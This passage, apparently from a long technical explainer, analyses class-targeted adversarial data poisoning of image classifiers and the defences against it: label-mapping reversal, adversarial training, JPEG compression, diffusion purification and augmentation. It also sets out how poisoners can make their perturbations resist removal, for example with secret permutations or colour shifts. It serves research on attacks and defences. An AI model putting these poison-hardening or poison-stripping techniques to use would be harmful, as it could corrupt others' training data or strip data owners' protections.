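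Yu, Zheng and colleagues mention the class-targeted poison, but it is not one of the five they tested. Iterative filtering might work on it, since a ResNet-18 learns its signal easily. But filtering would sort pictures by how quickly a network learns them, so it would not show whether an airplane picture contains cat features or a meaningless pattern.

A victim could also try to estimate the perturbations and examine them. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a way to do this without clean originals. The method compresses each picture so tightly that the reconstruction loses much of the perturbation, then trains a second decoder to predict what is missing. When the researchers added the estimated perturbations to clean CIFAR-10 pictures, networks trained on the result correctly classified 91.3% to 100% of the original poisoned pictures,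 so the estimates had captured the injected signal. This check covered six poisons but not the class-targeted one, and the paper says that adversarial poisons may be an exception to its assumption that perturbations vary little within a class.

### Comparing the victim with another network

A victim without clean labels can still build something like a confusion table if another network or a person labels the pictures. The results depend on which pictures the victim uses.

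The victim's network and a robust network both tend to predict "airplane" for a poisoned training picture of an airplane, so comparing their predictions on the training set doesn't reveal the mapping. On a clean, unlabelled picture of a cat, the robust network should predict "cat" and the victim's network "airplane". A table of both networks' predictions on clean pictures should therefore show the attacker's mapping in reverse. The victim can take these pictures with their own camera.

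An adversarially trained network is a reasonable reference because the victim can train it on the poisoned data. Fowl and colleagues found that such a network, trained on the class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison, classified 83.01% of clean pictures correctly. Suppose it is equally reliable for every class, and the victim's ordinary network labels 70% of clean cats "airplane". The ordinary network would then label at least 58% of the pictures that the reference calls cats "airplane", which is a clear majority. The reference would be much weaker on ImageNet, since adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% even on clean data.

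An ordinary network pretrained on clean data could reveal the mapping because the perturbations are likely to fool it. If it classifies most of the pictures labelled "airplane" as cats, and most of those labelled "cat" as frogs, its predictions show the poisoner's mapping. This works only if the perturbations transfer to the pretrained network, and only about half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD images transferred. The network must also have been trained on the same classes, or classes close enough to match, and a victim who already has such a network may not need to train another.

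Fowl and colleagues measured the main quantities in both comparisons, but for other purposes. They trained the robust network to test a defence, and their heatmap of predictions on poisoned pictures came from the crafting network, which the attack was designed to fool. The case for using a separate reference network as a detector is therefore an inference from these results.

A person can replace the reference network and is harder to fool. Looking at the training set won't help much, because the perturbations are faint and the labels match what the pictures show. The person should instead compare the victim network's predictions with clean pictures. Three different cats classified as "airplane" would be suspicious, since three random wrong predictions in a ten-class problem would all agree only once in 81 tries. Ten pictures of each class would give a rough confusion table for CIFAR-10.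 ImageNet would need 10,000 pictures, though a victim who only wants to know whether a mapping exists could check a few dozen classes.

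## Can a fixed label mapping be reversed?

Relabelling each poisoned picture with the crafting network's prediction restores much of the lost accuracy. Fowl and colleagues argue that a victim can't do this, because it requires the crafting network, and anyone who can train that network must already have the clean pictures.

This is largely right for the untargeted attack. Each picture has its own wrong class, so for CIFAR-10 the victim would have to find 50,000 new labels. With nine possible wrong classes for each picture, that could take up to 158,000 bits of information. In the class-targeted attack, the new label depends only on the old one, so the victim needs just one permutation of the ten classes. There are 1,334,961 permutations that move every class, so identifying the right one takes about 20 bits, which the victim can get without the crafting network.

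### Renaming the outputs

A victim who knows the mapping g doesn't need to retrain. The following derivation is elementary and doesn't come from the poisoning papers.

Let φ(x) be the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and let $w_c$ be the last layer's weights for class c. The network gives class c the probability

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot\varphi(x))}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot\varphi(x))}.$$

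Now take a second network with the same φ, but move each set of last-layer weights to the mapped class, so that $w'_{g(c)}=w_c$. The sum in the denominator has the same terms in a different order, so

$$p'(g(y)\mid x)=p(y\mid x).$$

The second network's loss on every perturbed picture labelled g(y) therefore equals the first network's loss on the same picture labelled y, so the gradients match too. If the two networks start with matching weights and are trained on the pictures in the same order, they still match after every training step. Random initialisation draws the weights for every class from the same distribution, so neither labelling has an advantage at the start.

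Training on relabelled pictures is thus the same problem as training on the poison, with the outputs renamed. This holds only if g is one-to-one, because otherwise two sets of weights would have to move to the same class. The training routine must also treat all classes the same, so it can't, for example, give some of them more weight in the loss.

With Fowl and colleagues' shift of three, the victim applies g to each prediction, replacing "airplane" with "cat", "cat" with "frog", "frog" with "truck", and so on through all ten classes.

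*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses the same symmetry to define a plausible learner. A learner is plausible if swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps the probabilities with which it predicts them. Any permutation of the labels is a series of such swaps, so the same holds for every permutation.

### Estimating the mapping from clean pictures

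To find g, the victim can take the most common predicted label for each class from a confusion table on clean pictures. Suppose that 80% of the clean pictures in each class get the same wrong label. In a test with 15 cats, "airplane" then misses a majority only if seven or fewer cats get that label. The probability is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{15}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{15-k}\approx 0.0042.$$

With 15 pictures per class, or 150 in total, the victim gets all ten assignments right about 96% of the time. This assumes the worst case, in which the remaining cat pictures all get the same second label. If their labels vary, "airplane" can be the most common label without a majority.

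The one-to-one constraint also makes mistakes easy to notice. If nine assignments are right and the tenth is wrong, the tenth class must have claimed a label that already belongs to another class. An unnoticed mistake requires at least two classes to go wrong at once, which has a probability below 0.1%. If two classes do claim the same label, the victim can test more pictures, or choose the permutation π that agrees with the most predictions overall:

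$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{c}n_{c,\pi(c)},$$

where $n_{c,j}$ is the number of clean pictures of class c that the network labels j. This is a standard assignment problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for 1,000 classes. The result runs from true class to predicted label, so the victim reverses it to get g.

The 80% figure is an assumption, but it is close to a measurement from another attack. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) introduced DeepConfuse, the auto-encoder method in Fowl and colleagues' comparison, in *Learning to Confuse*. In one version, the poisoner chooses in advance which wrong label the victim should give to each class. Feng and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a shift of one, so that the victim would classify a 1 as a 2, a 2 as a 3, and so on. The victim gave 79.7% of clean test digits the intended wrong label and only 1.48% the right one.

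A weaker pattern takes more pictures to identify. In the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations determined 43.7% of the answers and the visible shapes determined 16.2%. If a class's most common wrong label had a share of 43.7% and the next most common had 16.2%, 50 pictures would identify the most common one with an error rate of roughly 0.5%. For ten such classes, 500 pictures would give about a 95% chance of getting every assignment right.

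#### A thousand classes, or a guessable shift

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 15 pictures per class would mean 15,000 pictures. If 80% of each class's pictures again get one wrong label, the victim should expect about four wrong assignments. The victim may accept these errors, since each lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The victim would need 35 pictures per class to have about a 96% chance of getting every assignment right.

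The task is much easier if the poisoner uses a regular shift, as Fowl and colleagues did on both datasets. CIFAR-10 has only nine possible shifts and ImageNet has 999, so the victim can apply each one to the network's predictions and see which makes the most of them correct. Suppose the right shift would correct 40% of the predictions on ImageNet, and the other predictions are spread evenly over the wrong shifts. The victim could then identify the right shift more than 99% of the time with twenty clean pictures in total. A poisoner can prevent this, with no drawback, by drawing a random permutation and keeping it secret.

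#### The same estimate in work on wrong labels

Researchers who study mislabelled data already use a similar method. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, considered datasets with ordinary pictures and many wrong labels, plus a small set with labels they could trust. They first train a network on the untrusted labels. Then they estimate the probability that class i carries the label j by averaging the network's predictions over $A_i$, the trusted pictures of class i:

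$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(j\mid x).$$

Finally, they train a new network whose outputs pass through this matrix before the loss is computed against the untrusted labels. Averaging probabilities uses more of the network's output than counting votes, because a picture with a 55% probability for "airplane" counts for less than one with 99%.

One test moved a share of each class's labels to one other class. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data trusted, correcting for the mislabeling by averaging probabilities gave an average error of 6.6% over 11 corruption strengths. The error was 8.1% when the correction counted votes instead, 53.3% with no correction, and 39.6% when training used only the trusted data.

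A victim of poisoning shouldn't expect to get so close to clean accuracy. In Hendrycks and colleagues' data, the wrong labels didn't match anything in the picture, so correcting them fixed the problem completely. The label on a poisoned picture is wrong for the faint features but right for the visible ones. Also, if the estimated matrix is an exact permutation, it only reorders the outputs, so the second round of training does no more than renaming them would.

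### How much accuracy would come back

After renaming, the network's accuracy equals the share of clean pictures to which it originally gave the mapped wrong label. Its correct predictions become wrong, because g maps every class to a different one. A victim that scored 7.25% after training on the class-targeted poison therefore can't score more than 92.75% after renaming.

Fowl and colleagues came close to measuring the result. For their experiment on recognising cats without cat pictures, they also trained a network on the complete set of class-targeted poisons with corrected labels. By the derivation above, this is equivalent to reversing the mapping. They published a heatmap of that network's predictions but not its overall accuracy, and no direct figure seems to exist elsewhere.

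The relabelling result of 78.98% is a poor substitute for a test with a fixed mapping, because it comes from the untargeted attack, with a separate label for each picture. An untargeted attack can push a picture towards a class it already resembles, so that its visible shape partly supports the new label. With a fixed mapping, the visible shape always points to the wrong class.

The fixed-target experiments are closer. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, but the renaming argument also works in the other direction, so each network doubles as a poisoned one. When Ilyas and colleagues' network gave a clean picture the shifted label, the same network with its outputs renamed would have given the right one. Its 16.2% is therefore its accuracy as the victim of a poison, and its 43.7% is the accuracy after reversal. Nakkiran's two experiments with ordinary PGD can be read in the same way:

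| Data and attack | Accuracy as a poison victim | Accuracy after reversing the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Nakkiran, 8/255 per pixel value | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Nakkiran, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| MNIST, Feng and colleagues | 1.48% | 79.7% |

Reversal recovered more accuracy when the poison had done more damage. The toy score from the earlier sections, with weight a on the visible evidence and weight b on the faint evidence, explains why. The victim mislabels a clean cat when b is larger than a, and renaming makes that same prediction correct. Four results are too few to fit a curve, and the last one uses handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times 8/255. Still, Fowl and colleagues' victim had an accuracy of 7.25%, lower than any of the three CIFAR-10 networks,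 so reversal should probably recover more than 43.7%.

#### Evidence from retraining the last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 69.99% on CIFAR-10 by fitting a new last layer to 5,000 clean pictures, which gives a rough upper limit for renaming the outputs. Renaming only reorders the old last layer, and the fit could have chosen that reordered layer. If renaming alone gave 85%, a fitted layer would be unlikely to do 15 points worse. The limit isn't strict, because a fitted layer can overfit much more easily than a reordered one. A reasonable guess for renaming on CIFAR-10 is between 45% and 70%.

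They repeated the test on other datasets, again with 5,000 clean pictures:

| Features from | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained network | 32.05% | 8.13% | 3.64% |
| A network trained on random noise, one pattern per class | 27.35% | 47.41% | 23.30% |
| A network trained on adversarial poison | 87.06% | 44.37% | 20.22% |
| *Ordinary training on the full clean data* | 96.33% | 74.14% | 78.92% |

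The SVHN result is the most encouraging for a victim. There, unlike on CIFAR-10, random noise left features worse than an untrained network's, while the adversarial poison left features that nearly matched those from clean training. But a new last layer can combine features in ways that a reordered one can't, so the 87.06% result doesn't show that the network's mistakes on SVHN follow a permutation.

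The low figures for the two datasets with 100 classes may understate how well renaming could work. A new last layer for a ResNet-18 with 100 classes has over 51,000 weights, and 5,000 pictures provide only about 50 examples of each class. A permutation of 100 classes takes only about 525 bits to specify, so it should be much easier to determine from the same pictures.

#### When reversal is worth the trouble

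Reversing the label mapping is useful to a victim with perhaps a few hundred clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which are enough to identify a permutation but far too few to train a good network. A victim with 5,000 clean pictures doesn't need to reverse the mapping, since training on those alone gives over 80% accuracy.

### Mistakes that don't form a permutation

The victim can also correct predictions when the mistakes are less regular. Let $C_{ij}$ now be the share of clean pictures of class i that the network labels j. For each label j, the victim finds the class that gets this label most often, and always answers with that class. If all K classes are equally common, the accuracy is

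$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\max_i C_{ij}.$$

No other way of renaming the outputs gives a higher accuracy. For ten classes and some invented patterns of mistakes, the formula gives:

| Labels given to the clean pictures of each class | Best accuracy after renaming |
|---|---|
| 80% get one wrong label, different for every class | 80% |
| Half get one wrong label and half another, with each label shared by two classes | 50% |
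| Spread evenly over all nine wrong labels | 11.1% |
| Every picture of every class gets the same label | 10% |

Fowl and colleagues' claim is therefore a little too strong for the untargeted attack. The victim can't find the right label for each training picture, but may still improve the network's predictions. For example, if the network divides clean frogs between "cat" and "dog", the victim can rename both labels "frog" without losing anything. The victim loses any class that the attack never used as a target, because no label stands for its faint features. The victim also loses accuracy if the attack pushed pictures with the same label towards two classes, because that label then stands for both. Fowl and colleagues' example of a well-spread untargeted attack suggests that some of these poisons would be fairly easy to correct.

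Renaming can't help in the last row of the table, because it can't separate pictures that all get the same label.

#### Partial poisoning

If a tenth of the training set is clean, the network already labels most clean pictures correctly, and applying g to its predictions would make most of them wrong. The victim should therefore estimate the table from clean pictures even if they know g. For a mostly accurate network, the estimated table leaves the labels unchanged. Apart from estimation errors, the best renaming can't lower accuracy, since keeping every label is one of the options.

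A different problem arises when the poisoner perturbs only some classes. Suppose that the attack in Fowl and colleagues' face-recognition test pushed a protected person's photographs towards someone outside the protected group. The outsider's clean photographs would still teach the network the right name for the outsider's face. But if the attack pushed nobody's photographs towards the protected person, the network would learn no wrong label for the protected person's faint features, so the victim would have no label to rename.

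### The poisoner's trade-off

A fixed mapping makes the poison both strong and reversible because it pairs each label with the features of just one other class. A poisoner who wants to prevent reversal has to give up some of this regularity, and the toy score suggests that doing so can weaken the poison considerably.

Suppose the poisoner uses two mappings, a shift of three for half of each class's pictures and a shift of five for the other half. Cat features then appear under two labels, "airplane" and "ship". During training, the network can use these features to narrow the label to those two, but it needs the visible shape to choose between them. So b stops growing once the network has ruled out the other eight labels, while a keeps growing until the network can separate the last two.

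For an airplane picture with faint cat features of strength m, the score is a + mb for "airplane", mb for "ship" and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent on the training loss changes the two weights in the ratio

$$\frac{da}{db}=\frac{e^{mb}+8}{8m}.$$

With m = 3, and training stopped when the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the weights come out as follows:

| Poison | a | b | Answer for a clean cat |
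|---|---|---|---|
| One mapping | 0.68 | 2.04 | "airplane" |
| Two mappings, half the pictures each | 4.62 | 1.89 | "cat" |

The second mapping removes all the damage in this toy model, because learning visible shapes now helps the network fit the training data. Shapes are harder for real networks to learn than the toy model assumes, so two mappings would probably weaken a real poison without making it harmless. A company that changed its mapping every month could weaken its own poison in the same way, since anyone who scraped its site for a year would collect pictures made with 12 mappings.

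Two mappings also hide less than the 50% in the earlier table suggests, because that figure uses only the network's top answer. When the network relies on the faint features, it should give a clean cat high probabilities for both "airplane" and "ship", and a clean dog high probabilities for both "airplane" and "bird". The top answer may be "airplane" for both animals, but the pair of probabilities distinguishes them. With these two shifts, every class has a different pair, so a victim who looks at all ten probabilities could reverse much of the remaining damage.

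If the attacker gave each picture its own random target, the victim could recover almost nothing by renaming labels, but the poison should also be weak, as explained earlier.

Another option is a meaningless signal, such as Yu and colleagues' random patterns, which leaves no mapping to reverse. This supports Liu and colleagues' preference for poisons that leave the victim's accuracy at chance. The class-targeted poison leaves CIFAR-10 victims a few points below chance, but that difference matters little to a data owner if 150 clean pictures can correct most of the wrong answers. A meaningless signal can be easier to remove, however, as Yu and colleagues' patterns were with orthogonal projection.

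### Where the class names come from

Reversing a mapping always takes information from outside the labels. Suppose a dataset contained only the faint features and the labels, with no visible content. Cat features would always appear under the label "airplane", and the victim couldn't distinguish this from an unpoisoned dataset in which "airplane" was the name for that group. A plausible learner would perform equally well on both, and swapping the names would swap its answers.

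In the paper on the lethal dose conjecture, Wang and colleagues study a version of this problem that they call bijection uncovering. In it, k kinds of input correspond one-to-one with k labels. The learner can tell the kinds apart perfectly and only has to learn which label belongs to which kind. Wang and colleagues prove that even the best plausible learner needs a number of clean labelled examples proportional to k. The estimate of 15 pictures per class for a fixed mapping also gives a total proportional to the number of classes.

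The visible content of a poisoned photograph connects its faint features to their correct classes. A person or an adversarially trained network can therefore label clean pictures and supply the reference needed to reverse the mapping. But a victim who had the adversarially trained network could use it directly, since it would probably be more accurate than a poisoned network with its label mapping reversed.

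The clean pictures have to come from a source that the poisoner can't alter. Pictures from the scraped site would be useless because the network labels poisoned pictures correctly, so they would not reveal the mapping. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in their problem, a poisoner who can change a share of the data on the order of 1/k can defeat any plausible learner. A small number of changes can also defeat the vote over 15 pictures per class. If the network labels 12 of the 15 cats "airplane", replacing five of those 12 with pictures that get some other label removes the majority, and five is only a thirtieth of the 150 pictures.

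## Which defences remove the effect of the perturbations?

Reversing a label mapping requires clean pictures and a poison with a regular mapping. Other defences don't use the mapping, and instead alter the pictures or the training routine to stop the network from learning the perturbations. In 2021, only adversarial training was effective at this. Methods that need less computation now work about as well against Fowl and colleagues' poison, but newer poisons resist many of them.

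### Defences tested in 2021

Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences on their class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 victim. Without a defence, the victim's accuracy was 7.25%.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| *None, clean training data* | | 94.56% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on perturbations recomputed at each step | 83.01% |
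| Differentially private training | Limits each picture's effect on the weights and adds noise to the updates | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of pictures and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the pictures | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes patches of one picture into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each picture | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise within the poison's budget | 6.55% |

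Differentially private training limits the influence of any single picture, but it helps little here, probably because thousands of poisoned airplane pictures all push the weights in similar directions. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout leave much of each perturbation in place, still paired with its label.

Adding random noise to the images fails to remove the effect, even when the noise is as large as the perturbations. In the earlier example, a shared pattern shifted a weighted sum of the pixel values by about 443. Random noise between −8 and 8 typically changes the same sum by only about 5, because the contributions from different pixels mostly cancel. A perturbation chosen to oppose the pattern could subtract the full 443, and adversarial training searches for such perturbations.

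### Why adversarial training works

If the feature account is right, adversarial training works because it makes the network give little weight to the faint, mislabelled features. The network then relies mainly on visible shapes, which are labelled correctly.

In the two-class model of Tao and colleagues, the poison cut accuracy from 97.7% to 15.9%. The best robust linear classifier ignores the faint features and scores 84.1%. It falls short of 97.7% because the faint features are useful when nobody has tampered with them.

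Tao and colleagues also give a more general argument that doesn't mention features. Let x be a clean picture and x′ its poisoned version, with no pixel value changed by more than ε. Then x lies within the budget around x′, so

$$L\big(F(x),y\big)\le\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(F(x'+\delta),y\big).$$

If the victim's perturbation budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, the average loss on clean pictures can't exceed the average adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. Adversarial training lowers this adversarial loss, and so lowers an upper limit on the clean loss.

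The theorem's limit on the error for clean pictures can still be high. Even with clean training data, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* classified only 51.71% of test pictures correctly under attack at 8/255. A similar figure on poisoned data would guarantee only that the network classifies at least about half of the clean pictures correctly. In practice, its accuracy is over 80%, much higher than this minimum.

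The success of adversarial training is weak evidence that the poisons work through non-robust features, because the theorem covers any perturbation within the budget. In Tao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy from 15.70% to 84.18% against a class-targeted poison. It worked just as well against a poison that added one random pattern to each class, raising accuracy from 10.12% to 84.57%.

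Adversarial training on clean data gave 85.18% accuracy in the same tests, so the class-targeted poison lowered the defended network's accuracy by only one percentage point. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the defence. A variant called FAT did slightly better, with 86.05% when trained on the poison and 87.43% when trained on clean data.

The victim doesn't normally know the poisoner's budget, but a rough guess may be enough. When Tao and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the poison, the best defence budget was about 0.25, half of what the theorem requires. A larger defence budget reduced accuracy slightly.

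The extra computation is harder to avoid. With ten steps of PGD, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Accuracy also falls far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 loses 28 points on ImageNet even without poisoning.

### Poisons made to survive adversarial training

If adversarial training works by discarding non-robust features, a poisoner can respond by using robust ones. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* describes a poison built this way, called ADVIN. The poisoner starts with an untrained network and alternates between two steps:

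1. Perturb each picture towards the next class in a fixed order.
2. Adversarially train the network to predict those target classes from the perturbed pictures.

The poisoner stops perturbing the pictures when the network assigns 99% of them to their target classes, then publishes them with their original labels. An adversarially trained victim then learns to associate robust features of the target class with the wrong label. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 85.14% to 56.52%, while Fowl and colleagues' poison left it at 78.83%.

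ADVIN needs a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, whereas the victim trained against perturbations of only 8/255. The result is therefore compatible with Tao and colleagues' theorem. The paper also varied the victim's budget:

| Victim's training budget | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
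| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% |

Adversarial training at 16/255 leaves the poison almost harmless, but the training itself lowers accuracy to 68%. A poisoner willing to make more visible changes can therefore force the victim to choose between losing accuracy to the poison and losing it to the defence.

The attack depended on the fixed mapping. In a simpler version, which attacked an already trained robust network, two fixed mappings lowered the victim's accuracy under attack from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. Choosing each picture's target at random, or using its most or least likely wrong class, had little effect. This is close to the missing comparison between fixed and random targets with original labels, and it supports the view that injected features must predict the label. But the experiment used robust features and adversarially trained victims, so it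 doesn't settle the question for victims trained in the ordinary way.

Other poisons resist adversarial training in different ways. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 earlier poisons on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave 82.81% accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' poison, but only 62.51% on Chen and colleagues' self-ensemble poison and 40.28% on a poison that changes one pixel per picture. That pixel can change by far more than 8/255, which puts the poisoned picture outside the region the theorem covers.

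### Compression and purification

A victim can also try to remove the perturbations before training. Image Shortcut Squeezing, introduced in 2023, does this with ordinary image compression: JPEG, conversion to greyscale, or fewer brightness levels per pixel. JPEG represents small blocks of an image as sums of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely, which removes much of a faint perturbation.

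Purification with a diffusion model is more elaborate. The victim adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, and a model trained to remove noise then reconstructs a plausible picture. The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues includes a version of this called ECLIPSE:

| Defence | Class-targeted adversarial poison | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.41% | 18.26% |
| Greyscale | 20.99% | 89.09% |
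| JPEG | 81.32% | 78.91% |
| Diffusion purification | 86.33% | 82.07% |
| Random matrix transformation | 78.24% | 19.49% |
| Adversarial training | 82.81% | 69.72% |

These results may overstate how well the defences work against the adversarial poison. The poison was weaker here, since the victim scored 31.41% without a defence, far above the 7.25% in Fowl and colleagues' tests. With orthogonal projection, the victim scored 46.35%, compared with 14.74% in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests.

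The best kind of compression depends on the poison. Greyscale almost completely removes error-minimising noise, which suggests that this noise relies heavily on colour, but it does not help against the adversarial poison. JPEG is more reliable, bringing accuracy to between 78.91% and 81.58% on 11 of the 12 earlier poisons. Because these accuracies are so similar, most of the remaining loss probably comes from the compression itself.

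That loss makes sense if the adversarial perturbations contain non-robust features. JPEG compression treats the faint cat features that a poisoner added to an airplane the same way as those in a real cat, so removing the added features will also tend to remove some information that would help the network.

### Adversarial augmentation

UEraser (2023) alters the pictures during training instead. For each picture, it tries several random combinations of strong distortions, such as shuffled colour channels, and keeps the one on which the network has the highest loss. A network that relies on the poison has almost no loss while the poison is intact, so a high loss suggests that the distortion has destroyed it. This resembles adversarial training, but the alterations can be much larger than 8/255 because they are chosen to leave the object recognisable.

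In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) tested UEraser with code from APBench, a 2024 benchmark of availability poisons and defences. A ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison reached 88.39% accuracy, compared with 91.93% when trained the same way on clean data. Training used the highest-loss distortion for the first 50 epochs and a single random distortion for the next 150.

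Wang and colleagues got only 66.46% with UEraser on the same type of poison. Their shorter training, 80 epochs, may explain much of the difference, because Dang and colleagues say UEraser raises the number of epochs a ResNet-18 needs from 30 to 200.

GAA, a proposed successor to UEraser, replaces UEraser's random choices with a learned policy. GAA first trains a network on poisoned pictures, then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 image operations that raise this network's loss. A penalty keeps the altered pictures close to the originals.

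On the class-targeted poison, GAA scored 80.0% and a random search over the same operations scored 77.29%, both worse than UEraser. GAA had learned its policy on error-minimising noise, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The paper also gives the same two figures for error-minimising noise, so a copying error is possible. On a ResNet-50 trained on the class-targeted poison, UEraser, the older method, again did better than GAA, scoring 89.10% against 83.17%.

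### Victims that start from a pretrained network

Many practitioners would fine-tune a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* tested six older poisons on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With error-minimising noise, the pretrained network reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. With Yu and colleagues' random patterns, it reached 54.20%, compared with 13.54%. Its accuracy across the six poisons ranged from 23.17% to 82.72%, compared with 84.10% when the training data was clean.

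Pretraining lets the network connect visible content to the labels before it learns the injected signal. Like freezing early layers, it may help less against adversarial perturbations, but the six poisons tested didn't include Fowl and colleagues'.

The paper also presents BAIT, a poison for pretrained victims. The poisoner takes a picture of one class, adds the perturbation meant for another class, and adjusts the perturbation until a pretrained network predicts that other class. The poisoner then publishes each picture with the perturbation for the picture's own label. Because the perturbation was optimised to override a conflicting picture, it can compete with the features the network learned in pretraining.

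BAIT left the pretrained ResNet-18 with 14.40% accuracy. JPEG compression helped only at its strongest setting, quality 10, where accuracy rose to 68.08%. Clean images compressed to the same quality gave 73.95%.

### A poison made to resist several defences

Wang and colleagues designed their own poison, DUNE, to survive the defences in their comparison. It keeps the class-targeted perturbation with a shift of three and a budget of 8/255, but adds a constant change in red, green and blue to every picture of a class. They choose both parts to move pictures towards the target class, using several checkpoints saved while training the crafting network.

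None of the seven defences they tested raised accuracy above 60%. Diffusion purification did best, at 57.49%, while JPEG reached 28.88% and adversarial training 24.96%. A separate experiment shows which parts of the poison matter:

| Parts of the poison | No defence | Adversarial training | JPEG | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | 28.59% | 78.91% | 80.66% | 18.68% |
| Colour change | 32.41% | 42.47% | 47.25% | 70.93% |
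| Both | 26.28% | 40.70% | 42.54% | 17.99% |
| Both, using several saved stages | 12.54% | 24.41% | 31.18% | 11.85% |

DUNE's resistance to adversarial training and JPEG compression comes mostly from its colour change. This change is only three numbers per class, which can hold very little information about what a cat looks like, so it probably works mainly as a shortcut. The faint perturbation, which is close to Fowl and colleagues' poison, is still easy to remove when used alone.

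A victim who suspects a colour change can also normalise each colour channel within every picture, which cancels a constant shift. Combining this with JPEG compression brought accuracy on DUNE to 67.97%, more than twice the accuracy with JPEG alone. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the result as evidence of resistance, because accuracy reached about 80% on the other poisons they tested under the same treatment.

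### What each route requires

The figures below compare defences against the class-targeted adversarial poison on CIFAR-10. All are for a ResNet-18, but the tests used different training routines and versions of the poison, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Route | Accuracy | What the victim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.8–84.2% | Several times the computation and a rough idea of the poison's budget |
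| JPEG compression | 81.3% | Only the poisoned pictures |
| Diffusion purification | 86.3% | A diffusion model that can reconstruct clean pictures of this kind |
| UEraser | 66.5–88.4% | Long training with several distorted copies of each picture |
| Adding 5% clean data | 82.1% | 2,500 clean, labelled pictures |

The last figure comes from Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of supervised and contrastive victim models, and uses their strengthened version of the poison. With 20% clean data, accuracy rose to 89.8%, higher than with any of the other approaches.

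JPEG compression is the obvious first choice for a scraper with no clean pictures. It takes very little compute and works nearly as well as adversarial training, so Fowl and colleagues' poison offers a data owner little protection against a scraper who expects it. A scraper with a few hundred clean pictures could instead invert the mapping, but that would probably give 45% to 70% accuracy, which is lower than JPEG compression gives without any clean pictures.

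Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, and the defences recover less accuracy on larger images. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested defences against error-minimising noise on 100 ImageNet classes, but did not test Fowl and colleagues' poison. The victim model reached 44.02% accuracy with adversarial training, 41.12% with JPEG and 53.40% with UEraser, whereas clean training on similar subsets has given nearly 80%.
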